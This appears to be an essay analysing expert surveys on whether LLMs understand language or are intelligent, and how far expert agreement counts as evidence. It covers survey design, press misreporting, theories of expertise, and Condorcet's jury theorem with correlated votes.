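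Asked whether current LLM systems are intelligent, 3% of respondents strongly agreed, 27% agreed, 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed. The published total for agreement is 29% rather than 30% because of rounding. The question had no neutral answer, and one respondent complained that the survey needed more "unsure" or "it depends" options. For future systems built on similar technology, agreement rose to 40% and strong disagreement fell to 16%.

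Respondents could also pick which entities they considered intelligent from a list of living things and machines. Nearly everyone picked humans. LLM chatbots ranked above every other machine, between ants and amoebas.

The survey's only figure on understanding comes from an item on language understanding in a different part of the questionnaire. Respondents saw 13 criteria and ticked the ones relevant to their own use of "intelligence", then the ones that current LLM systems lack. Ten of the criteria came with a short definition. Generalization, for example, meant successfully handling new types of data and situations. Respondents had to use their own definitions for language understanding, creativity and consciousness, and Højer and colleagues moved those three to an appendix because the terms were not clear enough for the main analysis.

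Generalization (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%) were the most popular criteria, and 57% chose language understanding. Højer and colleagues call this a high degree of consensus on what intelligence requires. The consensus is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the average respondent chose about eight of the 13 criteria, based on the sum of the percentages. If people had chosen eight at random, each criterion would have scored around 62%. Agreement on the top three is well above that, but, as the paper acknowledges, two people who both chose "reasoning" may not mean the same thing by it.

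The three most popular choices were reasoning, adaptability and generalization, which 59%, 55% and 54% of respondents respectively thought current LLM systems lacked. Only 36% thought they lacked language understanding. Since about 71% denied that the systems were intelligent, at least 35% of respondents denied it without listing language understanding as missing. One written comment shows how someone might reach such a view. The respondent credited LLMs with "better language comprehension than any previous system" but refused to draw any line between intelligent and unintelligent things.

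The 29% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers think LLMs understand. Many respondents seem to think the problem with LLMs is how they reason and cope with new situations.

### Why 36% does not show a change since 2022

Højer and colleagues were surprised that so few of their respondents listed understanding as lacking, since many of the respondents study language. They compared the 36% with the even split of 2022 and wrote that it "indicates a change". This comparison is poor evidence that researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT came out, though they may well have.

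The main problem is that a blank box is ambiguous. The questionnaire only let people tick what LLMs lack, so someone might leave "language understanding" blank because they think LLMs have it, aren't sure, don't consider it part of intelligence, or were hurrying.

The survey's embodiment criterion, defined as being situated in a physical environment, provides a check on this. ChatGPT has no body, yet only 53% of respondents ticked embodiment as lacking. It is very unlikely that the other 47% think it has a body. More respondents (63%) said that LLMs lack consciousness, which is much harder to establish.

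If people who thought LLMs lacked understanding ticked that box only as reliably as people ticked embodiment (53%), then the 36% who ticked it would imply that about 68% believed it (0.36 / 0.53). That estimate is probably too high, because only 23% thought embodiment mattered to intelligence, and many of the rest may have skipped it as irrelevant. But people could also have skipped understanding for that reason, since 43% did not count it as a criterion. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to well over half, a range that includes the 49% from 2022.

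The two questions were also about different systems. The 2022 statement covered hypothetical text-only models, while Højer and colleagues asked about existing products. By late 2024, ChatGPT could also take images as input. A researcher could have rejected the 2022 statement and left the box blank in 2024 without changing their opinion.

The 2022 results cover only recently published NLP researchers, while the later survey was open to neuroscientists, philosophers and undergraduates. To detect a change of opinion, someone would need to ask the 2022 population about the same statement again.

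### Differences by field, career stage and research goal

Most fields in the survey by Højer and colleagues leaned against calling LLMs intelligent, but by different margins. About 86% of computational linguists did not agree that current systems are intelligent, compared with 73% of those who gave their field as "AI" and about 55% in cognitive science and computational social science. A majority in human-computer interaction agreed, but only eight people from that field responded, so the majority was probably five people.

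Højer and colleagues describe the "AI" group as among the most sceptical, but its figure of 73% was only two points above that for the whole survey. The computational linguistics group stands out much more, and a survey with more computational linguists would have produced a headline figure below 29%.

Højer and colleagues found that the criteria respondents ticked did not differ significantly between fields. Respondents from different fields seem to have disagreed instead over whether LLMs meet those criteria, or over what the criteria mean.

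The career-stage results are harder to accept as they stand. About 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed that current systems are intelligent, against about 23% of senior researchers. The paper gives these percentages without the size of each group, and it isn't easy to get from them to an overall figure of 29%. Suppose that postdocs and students agreed at an average rate of 52%, and that everyone else agreed at the seniors' rate. If *e* is the share of postdocs and students in the sample, then

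0.52*e* + 0.23(1 − *e*) = 0.29,

which gives *e* ≈ 0.21. Only about a fifth of the sample could have been postdocs or students, which is possible but seems low for a survey that circulated on academic mailing lists.

If students made up 40% of the sample instead, only about 14% of everyone else could have agreed. Among seniors, 23% agreed, so the figure for junior staff would have to be far lower, yet the paper presents seniors as the sceptical group. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire separated research students from bachelor's and master's students, and the 56% may describe only one of those groups. Højer and colleagues kept the overall figure of 29% in the abstract of the version published in July 2025, so it is the safer number to quote.

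The statistical evidence for a career-stage effect is also modest. The paper measures association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (one variable fully determines the other). The value was 0.16 for career stage and 0.27 for field. If career stage had no effect, an association of at least 0.16 would still appear in about one in 30 surveys. Younger researchers were probably more willing to call LLMs intelligent, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

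Answers also varied with research goals. The 16% of respondents who aim to create intelligent technology were more likely to consider LLMs intelligent, and those who study or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly. This may reflect bias, with builders favouring their own work and critics disparaging it. Belief could also shape the goal, since a person who thinks that LLMs are already intelligent has more reason to think the goal feasible. Differing notions of intelligence could also explain the pattern, because the option was to create technology that "qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'". Someone with an undemanding notion would find that goal more reachable and would be quicker to say that LLMs had met it.

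### One forecast in two wordings

When two surveys disagree, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the people. Assigning questions at random can separate the two, as in a 2023 survey of AI researchers on a different subject, forecasts of automation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, picked at random, so that the survey could include more questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The groups answering any two questions therefore differed only by chance.

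Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

The forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) are 69 years apart. The year before, the same two questions had given 2060 and 2164. The forecast for tasks moved by 13 years between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer by several times as much. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people picture a particular nurse or judge whom they can't imagine a machine replacing, while "every task" stays abstract.

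"Understand" and "intelligent" differ more in meaning than those two questions do, and are far vaguer. A survey could give each word to a random half of its respondents and measure the difference directly. Without such a survey, no one can tell how much of the gap between the 51% in 2022 and the 29% in 2024–25 comes from the word, how much from asking about existing systems, and how much from who replied.

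### How headlines turned a forecast into a verdict on LLMs

AAAI published its survey in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers with some outside contributors. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were from North America.

Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about instead of being assigned them at random, and people tend to pick topics they care about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the gap between how people perceive AI and what it can do, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If the share who chose AGI was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered the question about scaling, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 of them.

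Respondents rated how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still think the chance was one in five. They could also expect AGI soon from a new method, or think that LLMs understand language but fall short of people in other ways.

Journalists made the result stronger and narrower. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 76% of 475 respondents said scaling "will not be sufficient", which drops the uncertainty and treats all 475 as having answered the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* keeps "unlikely" and "existing AI systems" in its text, but its headline is about language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* went furthest, turning a judgement that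 one route probably won't lead to human-level AI into agreement among scientists that the models themselves are a failure. It described the question as being about "large language models" instead of "current AI approaches", and reported that most of those polled believed tech companies had reached a dead end.

A survey question about what AGI will require can be mistaken for one about whether current systems understand. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) states that current systems "lack the nuanced understanding and adaptable reasoning" of human intelligence, and in the next sentence gives a "stark statistic" from the survey, that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. A reader could easily suppose from this that 84% of experts had found LLMs lacking in understanding. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like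 Intelligence?*, most respondents thought neural networks would need help from symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

AGI, the goal in these questions, is not well defined either. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". A respondent who thinks AGI must equal the best human at everything sets a harder test than one who thinks it must equal a competent office worker.

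Another widely quoted figure is ambiguous in a different way. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the report led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of those who chose the topic disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. The chapter presents this as a sign that people overrate AI, but anyone who thinks people underrate AI should have disagreed too. Henry Kautz, who led the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that the public and most scientists underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". Brooks's reading is probably right for most respondents, since 74% also said that hype was driving the direction of research, but the 79% may include some who think AI is underrated.

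The part of the AAAI survey most relevant to the dispute received less attention. AAAI asked respondents who had chosen the reasoning topic which properties a process needs to count as reasoning. About 78% said that it must be possible to incorporate knowledge, 73% that explanations can be given, and 57% that it takes multiple steps. Only 37% required guaranteed correct results, and 24% required a formal system and solver.

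An LLM that writes out intermediate steps could plausibly meet the looser requirements, but it can't guarantee that its conclusions follow. So a researcher's answer to "Do LLMs reason?" depends partly on which of these properties they require. The chapter seems to treat the replies as disappointing, because it suggests doing more to communicate the importance of formal reasoning. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents thought LLMs lacked reasoning, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing which standard they had in mind. The survey's working definition, logical inference of various kinds, is compatible with either standard.

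### Philosophers on the Chinese room and conscious machines

Bourget and Chalmers invited about 7,700 academic philosophers to take the 2020 survey. About 1,800 (23%) did, though not all of them answered every question. The response rate was far higher than the 5% in the 2022 survey of language researchers, and, unlike Højer and colleagues' survey, the 2020 survey had a defined target population. For these reasons it is the strongest survey in the table. It is also the oldest, and none of its questions were specifically about LLMs.

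On the Chinese room, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that it does not understand, and 18% that it does. Most respondents therefore did not think that good conversation is enough for understanding. The question was only whether the room understands, so it is less clear what they thought lacked understanding. A philosopher who took "the room" to mean the man inside could answer no and still accept the reply that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

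A philosopher who thinks Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese may or may not think an LLM understands language. Searle meant his argument to apply to any program. But some philosophers may deny that a rulebook worked through by hand produces understanding, yet accept that a network that has learned from billions of examples, or a robot that can see and touch things, does understand. Others may think the room lacks understanding because it lacks conscious experience, and would say the same of a chatbot.

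Philosophers answered differently when asked about consciousness in current and future AI systems. Only 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current systems are conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. For future systems, 39% were in favour, 27% were against, and 29% were neutral. A journalist could report the first result as near-unanimous rejection of machine consciousness, although more of the same philosophers expected it to happen than ruled it out. In Højer and colleagues' survey, agreement about intelligence was only 11 points higher for future systems than for current ones, partly because it started from a much higher level.

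In Højer and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents listed consciousness as something LLMs lack, while 82% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey rejected AI consciousness. The difference could come entirely from the survey formats, because Højer and colleagues' respondents could leave the box blank even if they thought LLMs lack consciousness, while PhilPapers respondents who rejected the idea had to say so.

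Researchers can also ask experts only about the evidence and calculate a conclusion from their answers. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for consciousness. Experts scored LLMs on a series of indicators, features that might count for or against a system being conscious. The Digital Consciousness Model starts with a prior probability of consciousness centred on one in six and uses the scores to update it, separately for each of several "stances", or views about what consciousness involves. The resulting probabilities depend on the prior and on how the model weighs each indicator, as well as on the experts' scores, so quoting one as "what experts believe" would be wrong.

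Only six experts rated LLMs on every indicator, and ten more rated them on some, so each average rests on between six and 16 people. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and only six people had rated an indicator, one person switching from 0 to 1 would raise the average by 0.17. Averaging also hides disagreement, because three scores of 0 and three of 1 give the same result as six scores of 0.5. The researchers say they could compare results expert by expert in future work. For chickens, they had two complete sets of ratings. They filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves because they considered those answers uncontroversial.

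The paper calls the systems "2024 LLMs" and says this label excludes more recent reasoning models, but its examples include Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in March 2025. Experts who pictured that model may have given different scores from those who pictured GPT-4.

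## Who counts as an expert on what an AI system understands

The result of an expert survey on machine understanding depends partly on whom the surveyors choose to ask, because researchers in different fields tend to answer differently. A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other faces a similar choice. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how such a person could have good reason to trust one expert over the other without first becoming an expert.

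Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to work out true answers to new questions about it. Someone who is largely wrong about the subject's main questions is therefore not an expert, whatever their reputation. This definition is hard to apply to machine understanding because when two camps disagree about the main question, at least one of them fails to qualify, and nobody can say which without settling the question. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", in which an expert thoroughly knows the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. In this dispute, an outsider can usually check only whether someone is an expert in the weaker sense.

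### Choosing between an engineer and a linguist

Suppose a machine-learning engineer at an AI company says its newest LLM understands the contracts it summarises, and a university linguist says it understands nothing. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson decide whom to believe: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

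The layperson can rarely judge the arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. The engineer's claim that the model has an internal representation of legal obligation is esoteric, and so is the linguist's claim that it mishandles the scope of "unless". But the layperson can give the model their own lease and see whether it gets the notice period right.

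Laypeople can also compare how well the two experts answer each other. If the engineer can answer every point the linguist makes, but the linguist can't answer the engineer's, Goldman would count that as an inconclusive sign that the engineer knows more. Speed and polish are worse signs, because coaching can produce them. Comparing answers works poorly when the experts mean different things by "understand". The engineer may answer every objection with accuracy figures, and the linguist may reply each time that the model has no communicative intent. Each then seems to have ignored the other's best points, so a layperson learns little about which of them knows more.

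Counting other experts has a related problem. If most engineers side with the engineer and most linguists with the linguist, the total mainly reflects which profession is larger. Goldman also warns that extra supporters add nothing if they merely repeat what a leader thinks, like the followers of a guru.

Credentials show that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's grasp of its methods and basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning certifies nothing about theories of meaning, and one in linguistics may not cover neural networks. A whole profession can also have demanding credentials but doubtful expertise, as Robyn Dawes, whom Goldman cites, concluded about mental health professionals.

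The experts' interests also matter. The engineer may own company stock, and the linguist may have spent a career on a theory that LLMs threaten.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. A novice who watches someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning what it is. The engineer and the linguist could both build up a record by predicting which tasks the next model will fail. But no later observation will settle whether the model understands contracts unless they first agree on what would show it. A good forecasting record is therefore strong evidence that someone knows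 how models perform, but much weaker evidence that they know whether that performance amounts to understanding.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two views of how a layperson should treat an authority's opinion. On one view, the opinion should replace the layperson's own reasons, because mixing those in would only make a reliable verdict less reliable. On the other, which Lange prefers, the opinion is one reason to weigh along with the rest. The argument for replacement assumes that the authority reliably outperforms the layperson, so it has little force on a question where nobody has a track record.

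### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

The engineer might reply that only people who build LLMs are entitled to an opinion. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give a reason to doubt this. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without necessarily being able to do it.

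*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea partly to Collins's years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Collins is not a physicist, but in 2000 he argued with the director of the LIGO detector project about whether the team knew enough about noise to build its largest instruments. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has also twice passed for a physicist in question-and-answer tests.

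By this standard, a philosopher or a journalist could become competent to judge a technical argument about LLMs without training one, but it would take much more than reading a few papers. Collins and Evans object to "interactional expertise lite", in which people invoke the term to justify their opinions without showing that they have the expertise. Someone who spent years only among engineers would learn to talk about engineering but would know no more about semantics than before.

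The idea also grew out of an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers cannot act intelligently because they have no bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person can learn to understand a practice through language alone, but he held that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot be socialised into a community of speakers.

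Collins and Evans mean understanding "as tested in conversation or question-and-answer". An LLM that passed every such test would seem to meet this definition, whatever else it lacked. Collins and colleagues offer evidence that LLMs do not pass. They asked several to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected the pair. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for a write-up of the finding, not an opinion on it, and the study's main tests used GPT-5.1, which newer models have overtaken.

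The conversational definition is useful to sociologists who want to know whether a fieldworker has learned a science, but a linguist who defines understanding as recovering a speaker's intent has no particular reason to adopt it.

### Experts outside their field

Experts can also pass judgement in fields where they lack competence, which Ballantyne (2019) calls "epistemic trespassing" in his paper of that title. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. In Ballantyne's view, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

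Some questions call for evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions and discusses the example of free will, to which metaphysicians, neuroscientists and psychologists all have something to contribute. Whether an LLM understands English is also a hybridized question, because answering it takes machine learning to know what the system does, linguistics to know what English involves, and philosophy to work out what follows. Almost everyone who gives a confident answer is therefore making some judgments outside their own expertise.

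Experts who trespass on another field might defend themselves by saying that it has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence when the other field is astrology, but an engineer would need to know some philosophy of language to be sure that it was irrelevant. Trespassers might instead say that their own evidence already settles the question, but this is seldom true when well-informed people still dispute it.

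Experts might also say that their skills carry over to questions about what an AI system understands. Psychologists have found that skills transfer best between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit a submerged target after it moved to a new depth. In another study, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters gave a number, although the animals had nothing to do with the captain's age. Someone who runs a benchmark to find out whether a model has conscious experiences may also be using a familiar method on a question it can't answer.

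Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other field, work with someone from it, or answer a narrower question. Experts can also make their claims conditional. A linguist could say that if understanding requires communicative intent and this model has none, then it does not understand. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) shows restraint by treating language models only as models of linguistic theories and strongly advising readers against drawing any conclusion from the paper about how people process language.

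In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never explains who assigns questions to fields and overlooks the good that trespassing might do. The second objection is a little unfair, since Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, preferably in collaboration with others. But LLMs support Smith's point. They came from a tradition quite separate from generative linguistics, which explains grammar by abstract rules, and a strict ban on trespassing might have discouraged the people who built them.

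Who counts as an expert depends partly on who defines the question. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) illustrates this with the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land was contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. Official scientists treated the problem as one about radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, so the farmers' knowledge of sheep seemed irrelevant. If the scientists had asked about sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have counted as experts. Similarly, engineers are the experts on "How do LLMs process text?" and philosophers on "What is it to understand a sentence?", while lawyers who use LLMs every day might count as experts on "Can I rely on its reading of this contract?" Collins and colleagues would have practitioners and social scientists who study expertise choose the relevant fields together, though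 they admit that neither experts nor laypeople can always be relied on to choose well.

### What each field knows

People who build an LLM know how they trained it, including the data and rewards they used, and often which attempts failed. Some of this knowledge matters to the philosophical arguments. For example, an outsider may not know whether a commercial model is the kind of system that Bender and Koller's octopus argument covers. But people can build a system without knowing how it works. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that researchers still have only a limited grasp of how LLMs arrive at their solutions.

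Interpretability researchers try to fill that gap, and they have the best evidence about understanding as internal structure. *Understanding Large Language Models* calls their methods indispensable, but says that so far they have only partially explained processes simpler than the high-level abilities people argue about. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) warn in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that an overly flexible analysis tool can find structure that isn't in the model.

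Measuring a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces internally in response to a prompt, does not show what anyone should call them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses quotation marks when it first calls these states "thoughts", but refers to "thought processes" without them in the next sentence. The experiment on singular and plural does not depend on this wording, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

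Grammatical number is a category from linguistics, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that interpretability needs many more such categories. In their view, anyone who wants to explain how language works, in a brain or in an LLM, must in practice use the concepts of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". For example, in the question "Which book did Ana say that Ben read?", a competent speaker understands "which book" as the thing that Ben read, even though several words separate it from "read". Linguists call this connection a filler–gap dependency. Without that concept, researchers would hardly have known to look for the part of a network that makes the connection, alter it, and see whether related constructions change too. Researchers who did this found that such constructions share some structure inside the model.

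Some AI researchers doubt that explanations of this kind are possible. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who reasoned in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggested in 2025 that nobody may be able to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to understand. The results on filler–gap dependencies support Futrell and Mahowald on grammar, but it is unclear whether they extend to everything else an LLM can do.

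Even if Futrell and Mahowald are right, linguists would have a role in explaining LLMs but would not be the judges of whether LLMs understand. The two write that it is hard to maintain that the best models don't understand language at all, now that people can have long, coherent conversations with them. This may well be correct, but any attentive user could give the same reason.

Linguists also disagree about whether LLMs are relevant to their field. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a position called insulationism, which holds that LLMs are irrelevant because they need vastly more data than people do and make accurate predictions without explaining anything. Some specialists in meaning also set aside the meanings of content words (such as "lion", as opposed to "every" or "if"), which are probably what the public has in mind. Futrell and Mahowald quote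 two defenders of formal semantics who say that the field has never had much to say about content words, though not all formal semanticists would agree.

Cognitive scientists have long experience testing minds that can't explain themselves, such as those of infants and animals. Many of them use David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. This distinction helps them avoid the common mistake of assuming that an LLM follows the same procedure as a person because it gives the same answers. But their tests may not suit an LLM, and a psychologist may be unable to find out whether a test was in the training data.

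Philosophers know the standard arguments and can often tell when a conclusion does not follow. Many are experts in Goldman's weaker sense. Grundmann, in another essay titled *Experts*, reports a definition that may suit them better, under which an expert is someone who can help laypeople think about a subject. A philosopher can do this by showing that two people are using the same word differently, even without knowing which of them is right. But philosophers may lack up-to-date knowledge of the systems, including how post-training changes them.

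The best person to ask depends on the sense of "understand". Someone who has tested a model on many contracts can best judge whether it handles them reliably, and an interpretability researcher who knows some linguistics can best describe its internal structure. Linguists and philosophers of language know the arguments about how words connect to the world but disagree about them. No field has a test for conscious experience that the others accept.

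### Whether anyone is an expert on the word

Perhaps some group of specialists could decide which sense of "understand" is the right one. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that speakers often rely on specialists in this way, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold can't reliably tell it from a good imitation, but their word "gold" still applies only to gold because they defer to people who can test for it. If a chemist finds that a ring is brass, the owner does not insist that it is gold in the ordinary sense.

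It is unclear which experts could settle what "understand" means, as chemists do for the names of substances. People do defer to specialists in particular cases, such as to an examiner on whether a student understands calculus, or to a doctor on whether a patient understands a proposed operation. But these specialists judge people, with methods that assume a human mind, and their training doesn't equip them to decide whether the word applies to a machine. Researchers who study machines have given it several technical senses, including earning a passing grade (Leyton-Brown and Shoham) and recovering communicative intent (Bender and Koller). None of them has shown that their sense is what everyone else meant all along, so a competent speaker might reasonably reject their corrections.

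People can defer to chemists about what counts as gold because gold has a hidden nature, its atomic number of 79, which explains the colour and weight by which people had always recognised it. If cognitive scientists found a single mechanism behind everything people call understanding, people might come to defer to them about whether machines understand. But they might find several mechanisms, just as "jade" turned out, as Putnam noted, to cover two different minerals. If understanding is like jade, a specialist could say which kind an LLM had, but could not say that only one kind deserved the name.

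### Conflicts of interest

AI companies pay their engineers and often give them stock, which may gain value if the public believes that the products understand. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which would account for some of the gap. With LLMs, the direction of the bias is less obvious, because a company might prefer to deny that its model understands anything to avoid awkward questions about how to treat it.

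Sceptics have interests too. A linguist who has argued for thirty years that nobody could learn grammar from text alone stands to lose a good deal if an LLM has done it. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge LLMs as models of language by how well they fit one particular theory, a criticism aimed mainly at generative linguists. But Futrell and Mahowald regard LLMs as a success for the rival view that people learn language from patterns of use, and anyone who has built a career on that view gains from agreeing with them. The two also conclude that linguists should study language models, the subject of much of their own research.

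Some people are known mainly as critics of AI and could lose readers and speaking invitations if they changed their minds. In their study of LLMs and physics, Collins and colleagues write that the critics' job is "to produce as many demonstrations as possible" of LLMs falling short of human experts. Looking for failures is useful, but a collection of them doesn't show how often LLMs succeed. A company's collection of impressive examples has the same limitation, since it leaves out the failures.

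Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they consult may share it. A research community that competes for money and recognition, whether in AI or linguistics, might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence. Looking for an unbiased expert is probably hopeless. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from psychological evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

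Bias is a reason to check an argument, but it does not refute it. An engineer with a fortune in company stock can still run a sound experiment, and a critic with a book to sell can still find a real failure. Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word. If the critic publishes the contracts that a model misread, anyone with access to the model can try them, so the critic's career does not matter. If the engineer reports how an unreleased model did on a private test, the stock is a good reason to wait for someone outside the company to repeat the test before accepting the result.

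## When agreement among experts is evidence

An outsider who has looked into the experts' training and motives may still have little else to judge by than how many experts are on each side. That count can be strong evidence or almost none. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the oldest precise account of the difference in 1785, when he worked out how often a majority vote would be correct.

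### Condorcet's jury theorem

Imagine an odd number of people, n, voting on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Everyone has the same chance p of being right, and p is above one half. Their votes are also independent, so learning that one person is right does not change the chance that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

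where k is the number of people who are right and the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n. Condorcet's theorem, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, is that this probability rises with n and approaches 1. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of 101 and 97% in a group of 327.

Once the votes are in, the size of the majority matters too. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 51% agreed that some text-only model could understand language. If all 327 respondents took a side, that is about 167 in favour and 160 against. Suppose that each was right 55% of the time, whichever answer was correct, and that an outsider beforehand thought both answers equally likely. If "yes" is correct, 167 people were right and 160 were wrong, and if "no" is correct it is the other way round.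 The odds in favour of "yes" are therefore

(0.55¹⁶⁷ × 0.45¹⁶⁰) / (0.45¹⁶⁷ × 0.55¹⁶⁰) = (0.55/0.45)⁷ ≈ 4,

or about 4 to 1.

This result depends only on the lead of seven votes, so seven experts who all said yes would give the same odds. The calculation is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the count. Counts of 166 and 168 would also round to 51%, but would give odds of 2.7 to 1 and 6 to 1 respectively.

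The near-even split also casts doubt on the assumption that each expert is right 55% of the time. If 327 independent experts were each right 60% of the time, about 196 should have chosen the correct answer, and they would almost never divide as evenly as 167 to 160. A near-tie suggests the experts are not much better than chance on the question. If each is right only 51% of the time, the odds that the majority is right fall to 1.3 to 1.

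The regional differences support the same conclusion. Most respondents in the United States said yes, and most in Europe said no. If both groups were answering the same question, most people in one group were wrong, so it can't be true that every expert has a better than even chance of being right.

### When experts share their evidence

The theorem also requires independent votes. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes can still go wrong together if they have a common cause, such as seeing the same evidence or learning the same concepts and methods. Language researchers read many of the same papers and try out the same models. For example, the giveaway words behind BERT's high score on a test of argument misled everyone who relied on that test, so asking another hundred people who trusted it would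 not have corrected the error.

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' votes, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. The average of n correlated votes varies by chance as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes would. This effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 327 experts and a correlation of r = 0.1, the effective number of experts is 327/33.6, or about 9.7. Adding more experts would barely raise this number, because it can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

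Shrinking the seven-vote lead in the 2022 split in the same proportion leaves a lead of about 0.2 of a vote. The odds are then (0.55/0.45)^0.2, or about 1.04 to 1, which is nearly even. The table shows how the odds depend on the assumptions.

| Chance that each expert is right | Correlation | Effective number of experts | Odds in favour of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 327 | 4 to 1 |
| 51% | 0 | 327 | 1.3 to 1 |
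| 55% | 0.01 | 77 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 10 | 1.04 to 1 |

This approximation treats every pair of experts as equally correlated, although two students of the same professor probably have more in common than two strangers. The value of 0.1 is also only illustrative. To measure the real correlation, someone would need to ask the same experts many similar questions with known answers, and there are no such questions about machine understanding.

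Large majorities provide stronger evidence. If 90% of the 327 had said yes, the same calculation with r = 0.1 would give odds of nearly 5 to 1. That is far weaker than most people would expect from so large a majority, and only slightly stronger than the evidence from a 51% majority if everyone judged independently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which experts are usually in a position to judge well but sometimes share evidence that misleads them all. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence is helpful, plus half the probability that it is neutral. If the evidence has a 70% chance of being helpful, a 20% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being misleading, even an infinitely large group would be right only 80% of the time.

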